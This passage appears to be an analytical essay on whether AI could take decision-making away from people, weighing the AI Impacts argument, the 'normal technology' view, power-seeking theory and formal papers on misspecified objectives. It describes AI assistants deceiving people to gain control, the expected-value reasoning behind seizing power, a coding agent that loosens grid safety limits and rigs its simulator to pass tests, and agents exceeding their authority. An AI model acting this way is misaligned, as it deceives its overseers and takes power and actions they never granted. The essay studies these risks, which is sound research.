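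Some writers doubt that there was any control to lose. Chin and colleagues discuss two writers who hold that outsiders can disturb a political system but never direct it, and who recommend "attunement" instead, which includes shaping conditions rather than giving orders. Chin and colleagues reply that attunement is close to what they call control, and that we need some such word to distinguish people who can still steer a system from people who can't.

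"Transfer of optimization power" is more precise than most definitions of loss of control in one way, because Yudkowsky's formula gives a definite answer, at least in small examples, once an ordering and a baseline are given. But the formula defines only optimization power, not what it means for bits to pass from a person to a machine, especially when both can gain. It also leaves out the freedom to choose a new goal, which Chin and colleagues include in their definition. Bostrom uses "optimization power" in a different sense, so misunderstandings are likely. Anyone who has specified whose steering is at issue, and the other details, can usually replace the phrase with a claim like "caseworkers no longer catch the software's mistakes", which is easier to check.

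## Does a transfer lead to catastrophe?

A self-driving car takes over the wheel as well as the route. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* starts with such cars. Human control of a car may soon become a disadvantage and therefore rare, and the same could happen wherever people now use their judgment. AI Impacts is a research group, and the main author of this 2024 wiki page is Katja Grace, who also led the reading group on Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk.) The argument has five steps:

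1. AI systems will become much better than people at making decisions.
2. People will therefore hand most decisions to AI systems, wherever competence matters.
3. AI systems will often be able to take other decisions too, because deciding well lets them manipulate situations.
4. If AI systems make most decisions, people will lose control of the future.
5. If people don't control the future, it will be bad by human values.

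People can give decisions away (step 2) or machines can take them (step 3), so an objection to one route doesn't rule out the other. AI Impacts adds that the argument may still work if machines are only cheaper or faster than people. That seems right for decisions that people give away, since a company might accept slightly worse decisions at a thousandth of the price. But low cost alone gives a system no special ability to manipulate anyone, so step 3 needs machines that decide better than people.

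### Better decisions do not always bring power

Whether machines decide better depends on the kind of decision. They already choose chess moves better than any person, but METR found them weaker on tasks where a computer can't check the answer. Some decisions also have no agreed standard of "better". A program might forecast the cost of a pension plan more accurately than any parliament, but a forecast can't settle how much younger people should pay to support older people.

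Machines may not gain much power even where they clearly make better decisions than people. *Superintelligence 8*, another post from Grace's reading group, quotes an objection by the computer scientist Ernest Davis. Bostrom argues that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave people enormous power over other animals. Davis answers that a much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect. Bostrom expects a supercomputer to compare to a person as a person does to a mouse, and Davis asks what would follow if the supercomputer and the person were more like an elephant and a mouse. Elephants are far more intelligent than mice but don't control them.

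In the comments on the post, one reader argued that people 20,000 years ago were closer in capability to chimpanzees than to a modern person with the internet. Human intelligence has not changed enough since then to explain the difference, so most of it must come from culture. Another reader pointed out that Stone Age people had already spread across the planet, which chimpanzees never did.

Both points seem right, and together they weaken Davis's comparison. If people became powerful mainly by storing and sharing knowledge, AI systems could have a large advantage that elephants lack, because copying a program also copies everything it has learned.

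Skill in one field can fall well short of general power. One reader worried about an AI that traded shares so well that it gathered trillions of dollars. Another replied that the world would sooner close the electronic markets and make buyers sign paper on a trading floor. That would leave the AI with nothing to trade, however skilled it was, but it assumes that people would notice in time and agree on what to do.

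Bostrom lists six dangerous abilities, which he calls "superpowers", including hacking, strategy and social manipulation. By his definition, an AI has one only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilization. Step 1 requires only that machines make better decisions than people, which is a much weaker condition.

### How quickly people hand over decisions

Competition gives companies a reason to hand over decisions, but they sometimes hand over too many. Chin and colleagues describe how the payments company Klarna used AI assistants for two-thirds of its customer service chats and reported higher customer satisfaction. The company cut its staff, then admitted it had gone too far and started hiring again.

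Law and liability slow the transfer in other fields. If a doctor has to sign every diagnosis and answer for it in court, a hospital can't simply replace her with software, even software that makes fewer mistakes. But liability could eventually speed up the transfer. Once everyone knows the software is more accurate, a doctor who overrules it and is wrong may struggle to defend her decision.

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) gives the best-known case for expecting a slow transfer. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, both computer scientists, count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They object to treating AI as something like a separate species. Their thesis is a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future, and a recommendation about how people should treat the technology.

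The prediction depends on separating invention, innovation and diffusion. In his slides on the essay, Narayanan gives large language models as an example of an invention, and a code editor built around one as an innovation. Diffusion begins when individuals use such products to make simple apps, and continues as people adapt to what the products make possible. Each stage has its own pace, so a sudden improvement in models need not suddenly change who makes decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption in safety-critical fields to lag decades behind what the technology can do, because there is a limit to how fast institutions and regulators can change.

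Kapoor and Narayanan have kept to this position. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), they said they were expanding the essay into a book, which they planned to finish in late 2026. In June 2026 they still described their newsletter as analyzing AI as "transformative but normal technology, not superintelligence".

Employment trends give them some support. The journalist Derek Thompson, who admires the essay but asks what would follow if it were wrong, notes that radiologists' jobs and wages are still growing, although radiology recently seemed vulnerable to automation. He also quotes the AI researcher François Chollet as saying that AI cannot yet fully perform any job that existed in 2022. But employment is a poor measure of who makes decisions, because a radiologist who approves whatever the software finds keeps her job and salary even though the software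 now makes the diagnosis.

Narayanan himself may expect much of this. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, describes an interview in which he seems to foresee chief executives deferring to AI on most or all big decisions about running a company. If the post reports him correctly, he and AI Impacts disagree less about step 2 than about how long it will take and whether the executives would still be in control.

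Few critics have tried to settle the question of speed. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, suggests that the essay remains popular mainly because people want it to be true, which is not evidence against it. *Grounded Scaling* (2026) offers a test, predicting that agents' success on long chains of tasks will jump once they work in environments that can reliably verify their results. It would count a smooth rise as evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view.

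Their argument is weakest for AI research. The institutions that slow adoption in hospitals do little to slow it there, because nobody needs a license to let an agent choose the next experiment, and AI companies have few reasons to wait for anyone else. At Anthropic, the share of AI research that Claude "led" rose steeply within six months.

### Decisions that nobody handed over

Manipulation could begin when people choose which machines to trust with work. AI Impacts quotes an analogy by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which an eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to find an adult to run it. He can't tell from interviews, work trials and references which applicants have his interests at heart and which only appear to. Another AI researcher, Richard Ngo, describes a scenario in which AI assistants deceive people into thinking wide deployment is safe, then gain responsibility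 for increasingly important tasks until they effectively control large corporations.

Neither story explains why a machine would want control. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith offers an explanation in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He considers highly capable systems that make and carry out plans and whose objectives conflict with what people want. Power is useful for almost any objective, so such a system would generally have an incentive to gain and keep it. It wouldn't need to hate anyone or value power for its own sake. But a capable AI won't necessarily seek power, because the incentive depends on what it wants and what it can get away with.

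Two other philosophers have challenged the claim that power is useful for almost any goal. J. Dmitri Gallow argues that if we define power so that it must be useful, the claim is uninteresting. David Thorstad argues that the theorems about power-seeking, including those of Turner and colleagues, don't support serious worries about catastrophe.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) examines how much of the claim can be defended. He models choices as a tree in which the agent picks some branches, chance determines others, and every path ends in an outcome. From any point in the tree, the agent can bring about a range of *lotteries*, each of which assigns a probability to every outcome. The wider the range, the more power the agent has at that point.

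Tarsney gives the agent random utilities to represent complete ignorance about what it wants. Every outcome is equally likely to be its favorite, and it can have any pattern of preferences except indifference among all outcomes. Suppose this agent can open one door and choose between coffee and tea, or open another and choose between coffee, tea and cocoa. If it likes cocoa best, it opens the second door. Otherwise both doors are equally good and it picks one at random. Assuming it never likes two drinks equally, it opens the second door two times in three.

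Tarsney considers four meanings of "more power":

| Meaning | What the more powerful position offers | How often a random agent chooses it |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | All the same lotteries and some others | More than half the time |
| Interiority | Room to improve on every lottery in every direction | Always |
| Permuted inclusion | A larger range, but possibly over different outcomes | At least half the time |
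| Permuted interiority | Room to improve in every direction, but possibly over different outcomes | More than half the time |

Interiority roughly describes all-purpose resources such as money and computing power. Suppose an agent faces three equally likely outcomes, and more computers would let it raise the probability of any one of them to a half. Any agent that isn't indifferent between the three outcomes would gain from having the computers. Real choices are rarely this simple, because getting more of one thing usually means giving up another.

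Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what a random agent will tend to choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes and an agent can pull one of two levers. The first lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. The second lets it give any one outcome a probability of one in four and leaves each of the others at one in twelve. An agent that would be happy with anything except one disaster pulls the first lever, because the second leaves a one-in-twelve chance of the disaster. An agent that wants only one of the ten outcomes pulls the second, because one in four is better than one in nine. We can't say which lever an agent is more likely to pull without knowing something about its goals.

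The predictions are much clearer when an agent could gain nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Such power is attractive whatever the agent wants. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a machine cares about only one outcome, which it has a 99% chance of getting if it seizes power and no chance of getting if it tries and fails. If it has a one-in-three chance of that outcome without seizing power, it would gain from trying even if the attempt were 66% likely to fail, but if that chance is 90%, it would gain only if the risk of failure were below about 9%.

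People could therefore make an attempt to gain power less attractive to a machine by making it less likely to succeed, or by ensuring that the machine does fairly well without it. Tarsney expects his results to show relatively little about agents in a world like today's, where no one can get close to absolute power and trying is dangerous.

Like Bales, Tarsney points out that gaining power needn't mean taking it from others. In his example, some friends are ordering a pizza. They all like mushrooms and green peppers, but each would give way if anyone suggested something else, so each of them has absolute power over the toppings. Conflict arises when people want different things and won't defer to each other, which is the situation Carlsmith describes.

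The results are weak evidence about how likely real AI systems are to seek power, because developers don't choose the systems' goals at random. Tarsney is unsure how hard it will be to train the tendency out of them. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed cases in which their AI agents had exceeded their authority. These cases make it hard to dismiss step 3 as science fiction, though an agent that oversteps the limits of a task doesn't necessarily want lasting power over people.

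### Making most decisions and controlling the future

Software already makes far more decisions than people do. A phone decides many times a second how to adjust its signal, and its owner doesn't feel that she has lost control of her life. AI Impacts' key counterargument to its own conclusion is that people don't generally seem to become disempowered by having software far superior to them, even if it makes many "decisions" while carrying out their will.

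The counterexample shows that the number of decisions is the wrong measure. A woman's single decision about where to live may affect her future more than a million decisions by her phone. The transfer would support step 4 only if machines made the decisions that govern other decisions, such as what goals the machines pursue and who may change them. Ordinary software's record doesn't rule this out, because phones have never acted to prevent their owners from replacing them.

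Sienicki and Sienicki offer a more defensible version of the step in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (October 2026). They point out that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the ability to change the objectives, the rules and who has authority. The existential danger arises when people permanently lose that ability. Delegation could lead to that loss if people's influence weakened and the realistic ways of restoring it then disappeared, but each stage needs its own evidence.

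They also separate how much influence people have now from how likely they are to keep or regain it. A parliament that overrules its AI advisers every week has a great deal of influence, but if it is about to make their appointment irrevocable, it has a high risk of losing that influence forever. People in a country that has let machines run everything during a one-year emergency have little influence for now, but may be in less danger of losing it permanently.

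Sienicki and Sienicki count three results as existential: human extinction, a collapse from which civilization can never recover, and permanent disempowerment. Their formula for the total risk is, in words,

P(existential result) = P(catastrophe) × P(existential result, given the catastrophe) + P(existential result without a catastrophe).

Analysts can easily overlook the chance that people gradually lose all influence without any catastrophe. Suppose the chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe is 10%, and 20% of such catastrophes lead to an existential result. The existential risk from catastrophe is then 2%. If the chance of gradual loss without catastrophe is 3%, the total existential risk is 5%, and an analyst who looked only for sudden disasters would miss more than half of it.

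It is very hard to show that a loss of human influence is permanent. People who haven't recovered their influence after fifty years might still do so in the next fifty, and by the time anyone could be sure, it would be too late to act. It is more practical to ask whether people can still take decisions back. Klarna could return to human customer service because there were still people to hire. If every company had automated its customer service a generation earlier, the same decision might have achieved very little.

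Sienicki and Sienicki also compare the growth of AI capabilities with the growth of people's capacity to control them. The comparison is of limited use because neither quantity has an agreed scale. They acknowledge that safeguards may still have enough margin if the gap widens, and that a constant gap may already be unsafe.

### Would a future outside human control be bad?

If machines controlled the future, their goals would determine what happened. Two mathematical papers from 2026 examine what happens when a very capable machine pursues a goal that is only approximately right.

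*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) assumes that a designer gives an agent a fixed objective before the agent learns about its environment. The objective scores only outcomes, not how the agent reaches them, and the agent finds the plan that scores best. In the paper's example, an electricity company's coding agent has an objective that rewards fewer outages and good results in simulation tests. Many outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then changes the simulator so that its code still passes. The agent's score stays high until the grid suffers a catastrophic blackout.

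The company could add a rule against tampering with simulators, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many such loopholes to list in advance. They compare two robots that know nothing about what the designer wants. One moves at random and will probably fall over, which is useless but harmless. The other is superintelligent and skillfully pursues an arbitrary goal, so it may rearrange the world into something no one would recognize. They call an outcome catastrophic if it is worse than a threshold set somewhere between these two outcomes.

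Their main theorem gives a minimum for how much information about the designer's preferences a safe objective must contain:

bits needed ≥ (1/p) × D(t, s).

Here t is the safety threshold, and s is approximately the value of competently pursuing an arbitrary goal. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a yes-or-no event with probability t and one with probability s. Each outcome has some chance that a capable agent could bring it about, averaged over the environments the agent might be in, and p is the highest of these averages. The factor 1/p appears because an agent may be unable to achieve a given good outcome and so needs alternatives. If it can achieve only one in a million of the outcomes it might aim for, a short list of good outcomes will probably contain none it can achieve.

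With t at 0.5 and s at 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a million, the objective needs at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is smaller than many photo files. The theorem therefore shows that safe objectives are impractical only if good outcomes are far rarer or harder to reach than in this example, although the true requirement could be well above the minimum. Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing a single safe outcome might take terabytes, and that the agent might need millions or billions of them.

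A more questionable assumption is that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. Someone who learns that people hate a blackout in one city can guess that they would hate blackouts in two. A second theorem allows for groups of outcomes with the same value. Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement would still be enormous, but their argument assumes that each group is about as hard to reach as a single outcome in it. A broad group such as "the lights stay on and nobody gets hurt" is probably much easier to reach than any one outcome in it. If p were close to 1, the minimum in the example above would fall from 4 million bits to about 4.

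A third result, called Goldilocks' Law, is more encouraging. Under a mild condition, even a little information about the designer's preferences is enough for some objective to do better than acting blindly, provided that the agent optimizes it only weakly, because the problem comes from pursuing the wrong objective too competently.

Marklund and colleagues claim to cover any objective that comes out of modern industrial AI development, but their model leaves out much of how people use AI. Developers usually stop training early and then freeze the system, and the frozen system may not be optimizing any objective when people use it. Developers can also correct an objective as they see what the agent does. The paper leaves both cases to future research.

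*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista et al., 2026) starts with a machine that has passed a strict test of its values. In one example, the machine controls two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach.

| Result | Value to people | Value to the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
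| Both trains turn and crash | 0 | 1 |

The machine agrees with people about the value of three of the four results, but it wrongly gives the fourth, a crash, the highest value. One of the paper's models shows what happens as the machine becomes more powerful. The model multiplies each result's starting probability by e^(k × the machine's value), then rescales the products so that they add up to 1. Cross and colleagues call k "optimizing power", though it is a setting of the model and not a score in bits. If all four results are equally likely at the start, the chance of a crash is 25% when k is 0, 70% when k is 10 and over 99% when k is 50. The average value to people falls from 0.5 to 0.26 and then to 0.01.

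If people consider no result perfect, a single wrong value is always enough to make the worst result possible. A junction with ten switches has 1,024 settings, so a test would have to get every one of them right. Perfect results make the test easier to pass safely. If people consider 20 results out of 100 perfect, a machine has to be wrong about at least 21 before its values can lead to the worst one, because it must undervalue all the perfect ones and overvalue the worst. (This assumes that people distinguish at least three levels of value.)

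When the possible worlds vary continuously, no test that allows even a tiny error rate can exclude every catastrophic set of values. The machine might agree with people almost everywhere but place an extremely high value on a tiny region around the worst possible world.

In another version, the machine's objective includes everything people care about but weighs the parts differently. A restaurant agent whose objective includes both the number of meals and the customers' satisfaction might still buy the cheapest ingredients to serve as many meals as possible. Cross and colleagues show that the damage depends on the trade-offs available. The machine will always improve one thing if it can do so without making the others worse, so the worst it can do is choose the efficient combination that people like least.

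These results show that catastrophic values can pass a test, but not that training is likely to produce them. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this, and describe the tiny-region case as not particularly natural. Estimating the probability would require knowing which values training tends to produce. Cross and colleagues recommend designs that limit how hard a machine optimizes, such as *quantilizers*, which pick from a top share of the available actions instead of always taking the best one.

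Together the two papers support a narrower claim than step 5, namely that a future could be terrible if an extremely powerful machine pursued a fixed and slightly wrong goal that nobody could correct. A future outside human control might instead have many machines that limit one another, or machines that keep trying to learn what people want. Human control doesn't guarantee a good future either, since people could stay in charge and fight a nuclear war. Step 5 therefore also has to specify what it is comparing a machine-controlled future with.

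The philosopher Sven Nyholm questions whether control is always good. Self-control is usually a virtue, but complete control over another person is wrong. He argues that the more robots resemble people, the more troubling it becomes to want complete control over them, at least because of what it represents. This means that a future in which people gave up some control over machines could be better than one in which they kept all of it, though it doesn't imply that people should let machines control them.

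Some people would go further and accept machines as humanity's successors. Every generation eventually loses control of the future to its children, and few parents consider this a catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki note that some studies of civilization's long-term future include futures in which humanity's descendants or other successors carry civilization on. They classify human extinction as existential because they assume it would also destroy what made humanity's future valuable, and they acknowledge that anyone who thinks successors could preserve that value would have to revise the classification.

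The comparison with children is only partly reassuring. Children share their parents' biology and grow up among people, so they tend to care about many of the same things. Machines would have to get such concerns from training. If they did, they might build a future that most people alive today would admire, but people who value having a say for its own sake would still have lost something.

### The steps that carry the most weight

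Even if machines made better decisions than people in every field, and people handed nearly all of those decisions over, there would be no catastrophe if people could take the decisions back or if the machines' goals matched people's. The argument therefore depends mainly on step 5 and on the version of step 4 in which people permanently lose the means of revision. Slow adoption matters because it gives people more time to notice that those means are failing. Step 3 matters because a machine that seeks power has a reason to remove them, while ordinary dependence weakens them only as a side effect.

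Bad goals make both crucial steps, permanent loss of control and a bad future, more likely, so treating the steps as independent would understate the danger. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance that the most powerful machines have goals people would reject. Each step has a probability of 70% in that case and 5% otherwise. Each is then 18% likely overall, and multiplying the two gives about 3%. But the chance of both happening is about 10%, nearly all of it from the case in which the goals are bad. The example illustrates why evidence about what goals training produces matters more to the argument than further evidence that machines are capable or that people use them widely.
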